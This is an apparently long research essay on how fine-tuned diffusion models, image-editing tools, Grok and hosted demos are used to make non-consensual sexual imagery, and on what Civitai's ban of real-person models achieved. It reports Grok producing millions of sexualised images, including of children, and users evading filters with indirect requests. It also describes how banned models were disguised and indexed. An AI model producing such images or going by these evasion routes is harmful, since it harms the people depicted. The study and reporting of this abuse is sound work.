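The description of a fine-tune usually lists the words to put in the prompt. These trigger words serve the same purpose as the V in DreamBooth. With a LoRA, they work through the matrix A. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) reports that an input with none of the patterns A measures produces no change, and that a few patterns account for most of the effect. If every training caption contains the same word, that word presumably produces those patterns reliably, but other inputs can also trigger part of the correction.

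In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 models whose descriptions advertise something that at least one large model-sharing site prohibits or restricts. Of these, 77% came with trigger words. Many of the words are plain descriptions such as "long hair", but 27% had little connection in meaning to either the model's description or its harmful purpose. One uploader, who mostly published pornographic models, used the same personal identifier as a trigger in 74 of them. A filter that screens prompts for sexual terms or celebrity names would miss a word like that, so an online generator would also have to check the finished picture or the model itself.

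### What a fine-tune adds

Some fine-tunes teach a model to depict a character or person it couldn't depict before, as Creţu and colleagues did with the Pokémon Sprigatito. Training pictures of real people are often easy to find. Wang and colleagues found 16 models of particular online content creators that, according to their descriptions, were trained on pictures from the creators' social media accounts. The base model may already be able to depict a well-known actress, in which case a LoRA only improves the likeness.

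Other fine-tunes teach a style, or an action that the base model draws badly. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *LoFA* that a video model from the Wan family renders the prompt "a man is doing a kung fu side kick" poorly. They trained 2,630 LoRAs, each on videos of similar actions, such as yoga or dancing. The same approach works for sexual acts, which a developer may have filtered out of the training data.

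A fine-tune can also make a model do reliably what it could previously do only occasionally. Suppose a base model produces the picture a user wants in 5% of attempts. By the formula Creţu and colleagues use for the effort of an attack, the user needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of success. If a fine-tune raises the rate to 50%, the user needs only five. The fine-tuned model does nothing new in kind, but far more people will bother to use it, and an app that charges for each picture could hardly operate with the base model.

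### Comparing fine-tunes with their base models

Wang and colleagues tested what their harmful-purpose models could do that base models could not. They sorted the models into 17 types, including several kinds of sexual content, likenesses of real people, violence and copied characters. They selected 11 models of each type, or all the eligible ones if there were fewer, for a total of 170, and added 18 base models for comparison. They gave every model the same 34 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark, two for each type. The harmful-purpose models were run on each prompt twice, once with their trigger words and once without. A vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, rated every image from 1 to 5 for its match with the prompt, its visual quality and its harmfulness. Its ratings agreed well with those of two human experts on 100 images.

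| Models and prompts | Trigger words | Match with prompt | Quality | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | None | 2.82 | 3.73 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tunes, all prompts | No | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.12 |
| Fine-tunes, all prompts | Yes | 2.66 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tunes, own subject only | No | 3.06 | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Fine-tunes, own subject only | Yes | 3.01 | 4.04 | 3.49 |

On their own subject, the fine-tunes scored 0.35 points higher for harmfulness than the base models. Trigger words raised the difference only slightly, to 0.42 points, or about a tenth of the scale's range. On other subjects, the fine-tunes scored hardly any higher than the base models. The trigger words also made the pictures match the prompts less well, presumably because they pull every picture towards what the fine-tune has learned.

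The base models scored above the middle of the scale on their own, but this doesn't show that most of the harmful capability came from their original developers. The 18 base models included heavily retrained descendants of SDXL, which model-sharing sites list as base models in their own right. More than half of the harmful-purpose models that name a base are built on one of these descendants. The base models' high score therefore partly reflects the work of earlier modifiers, and the test can't separate that from what the original developers put in.

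The comparison may also overstate the fine-tunes' advantage. The base models' average seems to cover all 34 prompts, while the averages for the fine-tunes' own subjects cover only the matching ones. Many fine-tunes belong to more than one type, so some prompts count more heavily in their averages. If those prompts produce harmful pictures from any model, the fine-tunes' real advantage is smaller than 0.42. The averages also don't show how reliably the fine-tunes produce harmful pictures. The same gain could come from slightly more harmful pictures throughout or from a minority of much more harmful ones, and the difference would matter to victims.

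For sexual images of real people, the test has a more basic limit because it did not measure likeness. It used generic prompts and no reference photograph, so a picture could get the highest harmfulness score without looking like any particular person. Only 11 of the 170 models were included as examples of real-person likeness. A LoRA of Adam's actress could score no higher than its base model even if no one could make abusive images of her without it.

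Researchers can measure how closely a generated picture resembles a real person. *PSTF-AttControl* (2025), for example, uses face-recognition software to turn the generated picture and a reference photograph into lists of numbers, then scores how closely the two lists agree. Testing abusive models this way would mean making new pictures of the people they target. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images with the models they studied, for ethical reasons. It is therefore hardest to measure how much fine-tunes contribute for people whose faces the base model has never seen, although their contribution is probably largest there.

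### When one photograph is enough

Fine-tuning a model on a person requires collecting pictures and running the training, though Hawkins and colleagues report that 20 pictures and 15 minutes can be enough for a LoRA. In *No Way To Steal My Face*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with methods that need no training for each new person. These use an encoder, a separate network trained in advance on many faces. The encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, and the software passes this list to the image model along with the prompt. The image model's weights don't change. Once the encoder has been trained, the software needs only one photograph of each new person.

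Xiong and colleagues still say fine-tuning produces high-quality images and preserves detail well, but the newer methods are close. Hao and colleagues trained a network to predict a finished LoRA from one photograph of a face. It took 3.7 seconds, while training a DreamBooth-style LoRA took about an hour. It also scored higher for facial similarity, at 0.548 against 0.488. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the conventional LoRAs were trained on synthetic pictures of each person, which another program had generated from a single photograph. *HiFi-Portrait* (2025) also reports a better likeness than LoRA-based methods, but supports this with sample pictures, not scores.

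Editing models don't even have to reconstruct the face. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction, and the model redraws part of the picture and can leave the rest unchanged. An image-to-video model starts from a photograph and generates the frames that follow. In both cases the victim's face is already in the input, so Ben doesn't need a fine-tune of his colleague.

This change also weakens a form of self-defence. Several research groups have developed ways to alter a photograph almost invisibly before its owner posts it, so that a model fine-tuned on it learns the wrong face. Xiong and colleagues find that these protections work much less well when there is no fine-tuning to disrupt. Their own method alters the picture so that face encoders misread it, and they report that it works against both approaches. But it can't protect photographs that are already online, and it may be of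 little help against an editing model that redraws only the clothes, since that edit doesn't depend on identifying anyone.

If a photograph can supply the face, fine-tunes are not always the decisive step. They may still be for someone like Adam, who wants many pictures of one person in scenes that nobody photographed, but the case is much weaker for Ben. The photograph cannot supply the unclothed body, so if the developer has filtered out nudity, somebody still has to put it back. A fine-tune that does this is not specific to any person, and the same file works for every victim. *CopyCat* (2026) describes a harmless parallel, in which adding a single general-purpose LoRA to models that work from reference pictures improves the likeness, including that of faces, even though the LoRA had no special training on faces.

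A general sexual fine-tune is harder to police than a LoRA of an actress because it names nobody and has lawful uses. The actress's LoRA often has her name on it, so she can find it, researchers can count it and a site can remove it. The photograph that Ben uploads leaves no public trace. Wang and colleagues left out models made only for editing pictures or for turning text into video, so we can't learn much from their collection about how common such fine-tunes are. No fine-tune is needed if an editing model can already draw a convincing nude body when its developer releases it.

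## Which tools abusive images are traced to

Several groups of researchers have studied which tools abusers use by starting from abusive images or from the people who make them. The number of fine-tunes on a model-sharing site shows only what people could make with them. The researchers found mostly open models on the forums where skilled users gather. But in the winter of 2025 to 2026, xAI's Grok, a closed model, produced far more sexualised images in 11 days than any of these forums did in months.

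### Tracing the pictures on one 4chan board

Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads, containing 49,874 picture and video files, from the 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual images for them. The threads date from 27 January to 8 March 2026. Software first removed the non-sexual pictures, and a commercial detector from Hive then identified those that an AI model had generated. The detector tends to miss photographs in which only the clothing has changed, because most of the picture is authentic, so the researchers trained a second detector for those. In a random sample of 200 videos, over 98% were AI-generated sexual content, so the researchers counted all the videos as abusive. They counted 24,105 abusive items in total: 13,539 fully synthetic images, 2,363 photographs edited to undress someone, and 8,203 videos.

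Hive's detector also lists the models most likely to have produced a picture. The researchers used the top result for each image and the majority result from five frames for each video. The detector attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion or SDXL and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan, another open video model, although Alibaba reports filtering Wan's training data. Together these families account for about 58% of all the abusive items on the board, even assuming none of the undressed photographs came from them.

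That figure depends on how accurately the detector identifies the model behind each image. Cui and colleagues chose Hive because earlier research had found it the best automated tool for telling AI images from real ones, but identifying the model is a different task. Links shared on the board offer a partial check. Of 4,216 linked fine-tunes, SDXL was the base for 35.9% and Flux for 29.5%. The Stable Diffusion family and Flux are therefore the most common among both the images and the links, though Flux's share of the links is about twice its share of the images.

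Even when a detector's label is correct, it identifies a family of models, not how someone got access to it. If Adam makes a picture of the actress at home and Ben uses an app to make one of his colleague, the detector could give both pictures the same label.

The researchers excluded photographs edited to undress someone from the attribution because the detector often misclassifies them as genuine. These make up only a tenth of the items on the 4chan board, but someone who can get one from an app in a few minutes has little reason to ask for it there. The study therefore provides the least information about the abuse that requires the least skill.

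### Celebrities and other people

SDXL accounted for 36.4% of the synthetic images of celebrities but only 18.2% of those of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to the supply of ready-made LoRAs. Users of the board shared links to 1,451 fine-tunes that their publishers described as NSFW, nearly all of them on an archive site. Of these, 864 were LoRAs of specific people, and 98.6% of those LoRAs depicted female celebrities. A LoRA of a private person, such as a colleague, is unlikely to exist. The videos fit this explanation, since video models can work from a photograph alone and Wan's share was no lower for people who were not celebrities (70.7%) than for celebrities (61.0%).

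Of the 16,876 requests, 74.8% were for people who were not celebrities, an even larger share than among the finished items. Cui and colleagues conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles. Some clearly do, and a few of the most active producers ask for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. But the researchers only measured fame, and their classifier could not tell a colleague from a little-known model whom the requester had never met. They counted influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as celebrities, and the classifier got 88 of 100 test images right.

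### Skilled users share files, beginners get apps

*It Takes a Forum* compares two communities over 165 days, from June to November 2025. One gathered in a recurring thread on a different 4chan board and wrote 282,154 posts. The other used six Reddit forums about sexual AI content and wrote 78,308 posts and comments. The researchers read the text but viewed no images, so they learned what people shared and recommended but not what the tools produced.

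On 4chan, three-quarters of requests for resources were for things that let users make images themselves, such as LoRAs, models and prompts. The guides that regulars reposted in each new thread linked to 156 LoRA files of 141 female celebrities. The researchers found none of men. Users reacted positively to shared LoRAs 89.7% of the time, while 30% of reactions to commercial undressing products were negative.

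The researchers identified 54 commercial undressing apps on Reddit and found 3,683 submissions that mentioned at least one. Two-thirds of these submissions included a referral link, which can earn free credits for the person who posts it. Only one submission contained the word "consent".

Part of the contrast between the sites comes from the method, because the researchers searched Reddit only for the names of apps. But the undressing checkpoint that 4chan users mentioned most can be compared on both sites. It came up 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit. Adjusted for the different numbers of posts, 4chan users mentioned it about 16 times as often. It seems that skilled users swap files, while advertisers look for customers among people who would rather not deal with files.

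The skilled users, who knew how to run an open model at home, evidently also used Grok, a closed model, when it did not block their requests. Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of models on 4chan and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%, even before Grok's image editing became notorious. Grok was probably not the more important tool, since mentions don't measure how many images each model produced, and fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion usually go by their own names.

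Some beginners also learn. Among the few 4chan users who posted under a name, 71 started sharing generated images only after taking part in the thread in other ways, and 40 of them had first talked with someone who taught others. The teaching may not have caused the change, because anyone keen to start making images would probably come across the teachers anyway. Still, the pattern suggests that someone like Ben can become someone like Adam.

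### Who makes the images

More than nine in ten posts on both 4chan boards were anonymous, so the forums reveal little about their users. *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) reports interviews with 28 adults who make sexual content with AI. Most were recruited from an online community that forbids NCII, and three said during the interview that they had made it anyway.

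One of the three, who had a background in computer science and graphic design, had used an undressing app and had also trained a LoRA of a celebrity and posted it online. Another, a freelance software developer, had used face-swapping software and had taken a client's money to train a LoRA on a folder of photographs of a stranger. The third, who tests AI systems professionally, had got round an image model's restrictions to make sexual images of a politician and a celebrity. Three people are too few to show how common each method is, but the first had acted as both an Adam and a Ben, so abusers may not always divide neatly into the two types.

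None of the three described wanting to hurt anyone. They mentioned boredom, curiosity, money and the status that a new LoRA brings in a community. Another participant, who had built a generator for sexual images, told Mink and colleagues that undressing the person in an uploaded photograph was "the number one requested feature" and reported refusing to add it.

These interviews overrepresent skilled and enthusiastic users. Eleven of the 28 interviewees had written code, eight worked in the technology industry, and many spent hours a day on their hobby. Mink and colleagues expect that removing undressing apps would do less to stop people with these skills than to stop people who depend on the apps.

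The interviews also covered only adults, and some offenders are children. *It Takes a Forum* cites reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023 in which students used undressing tools on their classmates. The cases involved at least 600 victims, more than 60 of them in a single North American case. This count includes only cases that came to light, so it can't be used to estimate what share of offenders are minors. The cases do show that many schoolchildren have enough skill to use these tools.

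According to *It Takes a Forum*, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the United States, received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 about users who had tried to generate CSAM by uploading pictures or typing prompts. These reports must come mainly from hosted services, because someone has to see an upload or a prompt to report it. People who run open models at home would hardly ever appear in them.

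### Grok in the winter of 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images. Users of X could already summon the chatbot by mentioning it in a public reply, and now they could ask it to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted. Grok would publish the result in the same thread, so an abuser could make and spread an image with one reply. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that this used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else.

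Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that on 31 December the detection company Copyleaks saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reports that by 6 January governments around the world were objecting.

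On 9 January, X limited image editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Futurism (2026) noted that those subscribers could still undress people in images. On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly kept doing so.

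The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had made in 11 days. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre also estimated that 23,338 images were sexualised pictures of children. That estimate is based on about 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by a fifth in either direction. A separate review by The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that Grok had made 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

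The 3 million is not a count of NCII. The centre cautioned that it had not looked at the original photographs or prompts and could not determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures may show people who asked for them, and many would not count as explicit on 4chan. But if only one in a hundred was a non-consensual image as explicit as those Cui and colleagues collected, Grok would still have made 30,000 of them in 11 days, more than the 4chan board's total for 41 days.

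Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations, and the European Commission opened a formal one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The British case went on for much of the year, and Ofcom, the country's communications regulator, published an update in mid-October, *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

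Fontana and colleagues measured how much abuse remained after X's changes. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and could analyse 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An open vision-language model flagged 2,643 of these, and one researcher checked each by hand. In 1,526 conversations, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

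The 65% and 3% figures can't be compared to show a decline, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate judged how the finished pictures looked, while Fontana and colleagues also required an explicit request about a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before January, so they can't tell whether X's measures reduced the abuse. They found that it continued throughout the period, and that the nine most active of the 839 users involved accounted for a fifth of the cases.

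The abuse was hard to block because many requests were indirect. Users asked Grok outright to remove clothing or show more of the body in only 42.2% of requests. In others, they asked for a different outfit, a more transparent fabric or a new pose, and a filter for nudity or explicit words would miss many of these.

Grok shows that mass abuse does not require open weights. Because its weights were closed, xAI and X could change the product for everyone within weeks, which Stability AI could not do with Stable Diffusion. How much this helps depends on the company. In this case, the company acted after millions of images had appeared, and its measures left gaps.

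### Why nobody can divide the abuse among the routes

None of these studies can show what shares of all abusive images come from fine-tunes that people run at home, undressing services and chatbots like Grok. Each study looks at a single place or kind of tool, and the choice of place strongly affects the results, including who the targets appear to be.

| Where the researchers looked | What they counted | Share who were not public figures |
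|---|---|---|
| 4chan request board, early 2026 (Cui and colleagues) | Abusive images and videos | 55.8% |
| The same board | Requests | 74.8% |
| Another 4chan board, June to November 2025 (*It Takes a Forum*) | Requests that the text linked to a public figure or a private person | 3% |
| Grok's public replies on X, February to March 2026 (Fontana and colleagues) | People in the images | 22.7% |

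The 3% in the third row comes from 190 requests for private people and 6,098 for celebrities. Some of the gap between the two 4chan boards reflects a difference in method, because the text of a request that consists of a photograph and a few words may not show whom it is about. But the boards also have different users. One serves people who want a picture of somebody in particular, and the other serves people who collect and train LoRAs of celebrities. Studying only one board would therefore give a very different picture of the victims, and probably of the tools, than studying only the other. The figure for Grok is also rough, because the software that sorted people by public role was right only 52% of the time, and the researchers think it missed some private people.

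The data on tools also depends on where it comes from. 4chan attracts people who can run open models, so studies of 4chan find open models. NCMEC gets most of its reports from companies that can see what their users type, so those reports mostly concern hosted systems. *It Takes a Forum* cites school cases involving unnamed AI "nudify" tools.

Platforms could fill some of the gaps but have been reluctant to. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data under the Digital Services Act before collecting the conversations themselves, but X refused. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, and that the problem there goes well beyond Grok. He quotes a post that asks readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and that post could have come from any of the apps in this trade.

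Researchers can't see much of the rest. Some 4chan regulars move their most extreme material to encrypted messaging groups, partly because they believe the law doesn't reach them there. Images that people make at home and never share don't appear in any of these studies. A woman who finds a fake of herself online usually has only the picture, so she can't tell whether it came from a LoRA, an app or a chatbot.

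## Model-sharing sites and what removing models achieved

Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the sexual fine-tunes that users of one 4chan board shared in early 2026 had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face. Civitai had hosted models of real people for two and a half years before it banned them in May 2025. By then users had downloaded these models about 15 million times, and some had started copying them to other sites. The ban made the files harder to come across but did not remove them from the internet, and nobody has measured whether it reduced the number of abusive images.

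### What the sites do besides storing files

Civitai opened in 2022. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Each model has a page with its name, tags, sample pictures and download count, and visitors can search the pages and sort them by popularity. Before the ban, Adam, the invented user who wants sexual pictures of an actress, could search for her name, compare several LoRAs of her by their sample pictures and pick the most downloaded one. Civitai also runs models on its own servers and can train LoRAs there on pictures that users upload, so users don't need a powerful computer.

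Users can tip uploaders in Buzz, a site currency that costs a dollar per thousand. Hawkins and colleagues found that models of real people had collected almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips by the end of 2024. That is roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model, so tips can't explain why people made so many. Some uploaders earn more by taking commissions elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found a network of 668 models, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters. Nearly all of them linked to a price list for new LoRAs and a record of 914 completed orders.

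Civitai also lets users post bounties, which offer Buzz for something that doesn't exist yet. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most (2,984) were for a LoRA, and 48% were NSFW. The average reward was about $6. In 323 cases, the user wanted the likeness of a real person. The person was a woman in 289 of these cases, and actors were requested most often.

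Only 24 of the 323 requests were also explicit, but that is probably an undercount. The language model the researchers used to search for real people refused to process explicit pictures, so it could check only the titles and descriptions of those requests. The other 299 could also lead to sexual use, since users can combine LoRAs.

On requests for a real person, which it called bounties, Civitai displayed a notice limiting them to work-safe images and giving the person a way to have the request removed. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 58.3% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones, which most plainly broke the rules. With only 24 explicit requests, the size of that gap is uncertain. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted.

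### How many models of real people there were

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's data interface to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads. The first was uploaded in November 2022, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024. Not all the people depicted were famous. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the people had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

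The finding that 96% of such models depict women comes from a separate, smaller set. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names and labelled 15,349 by hand. They found 2,083 that depicted a real person, 2,008 of them female. Fewer than 200 of the 2,083 were on Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted women, so the 96% figure probably holds for the larger set.

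We don't know how many of the 34,439 models were made to produce sexual images. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of them "sexy" but only 77 "nude" and 46 "NSFW". They had reason to avoid the last two tags because Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people. But the rule covered what visitors could see on the site, not what a model could produce, so an uploader could illustrate a LoRA with innocent portraits and people who downloaded it could still use it to make sexual images. Download counts are just as hard to interpret, because one file can be used to make thousands of abusive pictures or none.

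Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted 231,252 models across all of Civitai by January 2025, of which 221,304 were LoRAs and other add-ons. They found that about 15% of the add-ons imitated a particular person. That is about 33,000, close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues. They also found that the share of the site's pictures rated above "safe for work" had risen from 41% to 80% in two years, though the lowest of those ratings includes pictures that show only revealing clothes.

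Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, according to *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media drawing on Wagner and Cetinic's research. This fits the earlier counts fairly well, since at 2,400 uploads a month, users would have added about 12,000 models between December 2024 and the ban.

Wang and colleagues did the widest survey. They searched eight sites with 99 keywords and had a language model classify the results by their descriptions. They found 23,947 harmful models up to May 2026, made up of 22,806 LoRAs and 1,141 checkpoints. Civitai had 10,678, an archive site had 8,318 and Hugging Face had 621. They counted each version of a model separately, as well as each copy on another site.

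A model counts as harmful if even one site restricts what it advertises, so the total includes much that is lawful in many countries. About 76% of the models are for sexual content or nudity, 38% copy characters or other protected material, and some do both. Only 935 are models of real people.

| Source | Where and when | What it counted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai, to December 2024 | Models tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
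| Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai, to January 2025 | Add-ons that imitate a particular person | about 33,000 |
| 404 Media | Civitai, after May 2025 | Deleted models of real people | at least 50,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight sites, to May 2026 | Models of real people that a search for harmful content turned up | 935 |

The two studies searched for models differently, so the difference between 35,000 and 935 doesn't measure how far the number of such models fell. Wang and colleagues searched for words like "NSFW" and "nudify", so they would probably have missed a LoRA whose page contained only an actress's name and a few portraits. Hawkins and colleagues would have included it if it had the celebrity tag. The ban must account for some of the difference, because Civitai had deleted its models of real people by the time Wang and colleagues finished, but how much is unclear from these two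 studies.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day a large batch of its models appeared on the archive site, and April 2025 became the month with the most new entries in Wang and colleagues' data. The batch looks more like a bulk import by the people who run the archive than thousands of separate decisions by uploaders, because so many models appeared in a single day and everything the researchers found on the archive site was copied from another site. Wang and colleagues instead describe it as a migration, and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to put their models. But uploaders added almost as many new harmful models to Civitai in May (446) as in April (451).

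Civitai then banned models of real people in May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited new laws in the United States and Europe as well as pressure from payment processors. Users had expected the ban and were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing their models, which also gave the archivists time to copy them.

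In July 2025 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted. The copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them there by searching for a celebrity. The archivists had built a separate index that showed what each file was and linked to the copy. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of the deleted models' names, old addresses and hashes, and the reporter looked these up in the index. Other copies may have existed on other hosts or on people's own computers, and hundreds of people in the Discord channel were still looking for more.

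Wang and colleagues followed similar links a year later. The archive site keeps its backup files mainly on Hugging Face, and the links for 2,099 harmful models led to 3,820 files in 942 collections, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Two of the collections contained the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit for one folder. Four-fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one, and only 12% had Hugging Face's label for adult content. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and users are unlikely to report a file that has no description.

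Of the 8,318 harmful models on the archive site, 997 (11.99%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. Most of the others were still on the site they came from, as might be expected, since many are pornographic models that break no rule there. The archive therefore mainly duplicates what people can get elsewhere, and is useful to abusers for the small share of models that they can't.

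Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the NSFW models that 4chan users shared through an archive site in early 2026 had disappeared from their original site at least once and were still available. This is five times the share that Wang and colleagues found, but the two figures are compatible. People can link directly to models that are still on Civitai, so archive links will tend to be for models that have gone. Cui and colleagues also looked at a board where people make sexual images of real women, using the kind of model that Civitai had banned.

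*It Takes a Forum*, a study of a different 4chan community and six Reddit forums, is weaker evidence of displacement. It reports that the 4chan users briefly mentioned LoRAs, models and other resources more often in July and August 2025, and suggests that Civitai's ban may have pushed this trade onto the forum. But the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so we can't tell what was normal before it. The count also includes all mentions, not just requests. Over the whole period, users mentioned file-sharing services 4,014 times and model-sharing sites 1,730 times, so they seem to have relied more on channels without public search or rankings, though they may have done so before the ban too.

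### What became harder

Visitors to Civitai can no longer search for an actress and choose from a page of LoRAs of her, with sample pictures and download counts. The site's rankings no longer show these LoRAs to people who came for something else, and users can't run them on Civitai's servers. To use one now, a person has to know that an archive exists, find it, and either run the model themselves or find another service that will.

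That is a small obstacle for someone who already uses the right forum. Regulars on the 4chan board that *It Takes a Forum* covers kept reposting links to celebrity LoRAs, but there were gaps even there. In July 2025 one user complained that they couldn't find LoRAs of two celebrities, and wrote that people had to make new ones privately since Civitai's ban. This is only one post, but it is consistent with 404 Media's finding that about a tenth of the deleted models had reached Hugging Face.

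The ban probably had more effect on casual users. Civitai had more than 12 million visitors a month, while the archivists' Discord channel had hundreds of members. Many more people will have downloaded from the archive, but its audience was very probably far smaller than Civitai's. Almost half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded celebrity models to Civitai had uploaded just one, while one user had uploaded 975. The ban also took away most of the reward for making new models, because uploaders whose work appears under a disguised name on somebody else's account get no tips and little recognition. Some may have stopped for that reason.

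None of this shows that abuse fell. *It Takes a Forum* cites Civitai's policy as evidence that a host can act effectively and that researchers can measure the result, but it has no data from before the ban for comparison. The clear fall it does measure is in Reddit mentions of a commercial undressing app, which dropped sharply after the app's operator changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel the credits users earned by recruiting others. Some users moved to other apps. The drop suggests that promotion depends on rewards, but it involved neither Civitai nor LoRAs.

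The evidence about the images themselves dates from after the ban. Cui and colleagues began collecting images about eight months later, and SDXL, the base for many celebrity LoRAs, still accounted for over a third of the synthetic celebrity images. Without an earlier count from the same board, this shows only that the ban did not end the practice. The ban could hardly have affected Ben, who wants a fake nude of a colleague and uses an app, because nobody had uploaded a LoRA of her for Civitai to delete.

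The ban also made it harder for women to get models of themselves removed. On Civitai, an actress could find the page with her name on it and ask the site to take it down. She can't find a file called "Test model" because it doesn't have her name on it, and the archive site that identifies such files publishes no procedure for removing anything.

### Hugging Face's response to the copies

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the re-uploaded models were still on Hugging Face more than a week after 404 Media's article. One was for making sexual images that resembled an actress as a teenager. A Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report any they knew of. After Transformer sent a list of web addresses, the company removed some of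 the models but not all, and it did not ban the few users who had uploaded most of them.

The site's rules may not have covered all of the files. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would apply to almost any LoRA of a celebrity. 404 Media found a ban on sexual content without consent, but nothing that explicitly prohibited models of real people. On 404 Media's reading, a moderator would have to decide what a LoRA was for, which is hard to tell from a file called "LORA".

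The company seems to handle other kinds of model similarly. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others remained.

### Demos that run on Hugging Face's own computers

Hugging Face also hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, web pages where visitors can try a model without installing it. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a three-part investigation of these hosted demos and the models behind them. It did not test the downloadable LoRAs of named people that 404 Media had found a year earlier, so it can't show whether Hugging Face had dealt with those.

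For the first part, the researchers collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's instructions or uploaded photograph.

The researchers then gave the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and plainly asked each model to undress her. Seven complied. Mainstream products such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*. The researchers chose the Spaces from the general image-editing category, not from those labelled NSFW, so a visitor would not have had to look for a specialised tool.

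To find out what people use such demos for, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, about 650 or three-fifths of the total, were requests to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. Of the people to be undressed or sexualised, 95% were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) involved a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person, so the demos seem to attract people like Ben much more than people like Adam.

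Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high. People whose requests other services refuse have more reason to try one unknown Space after another than people editing ordinary photographs, who have many good tools to choose from. Some people may also have reworded and resent a request after getting an error message, and the researchers couldn't identify repeat visitors because they had deliberately recorded nothing that would let them. They also couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people. Even if the true share for a typical Space were only a quarter of 73%, or about 18%, it would still be a large part of the traffic.

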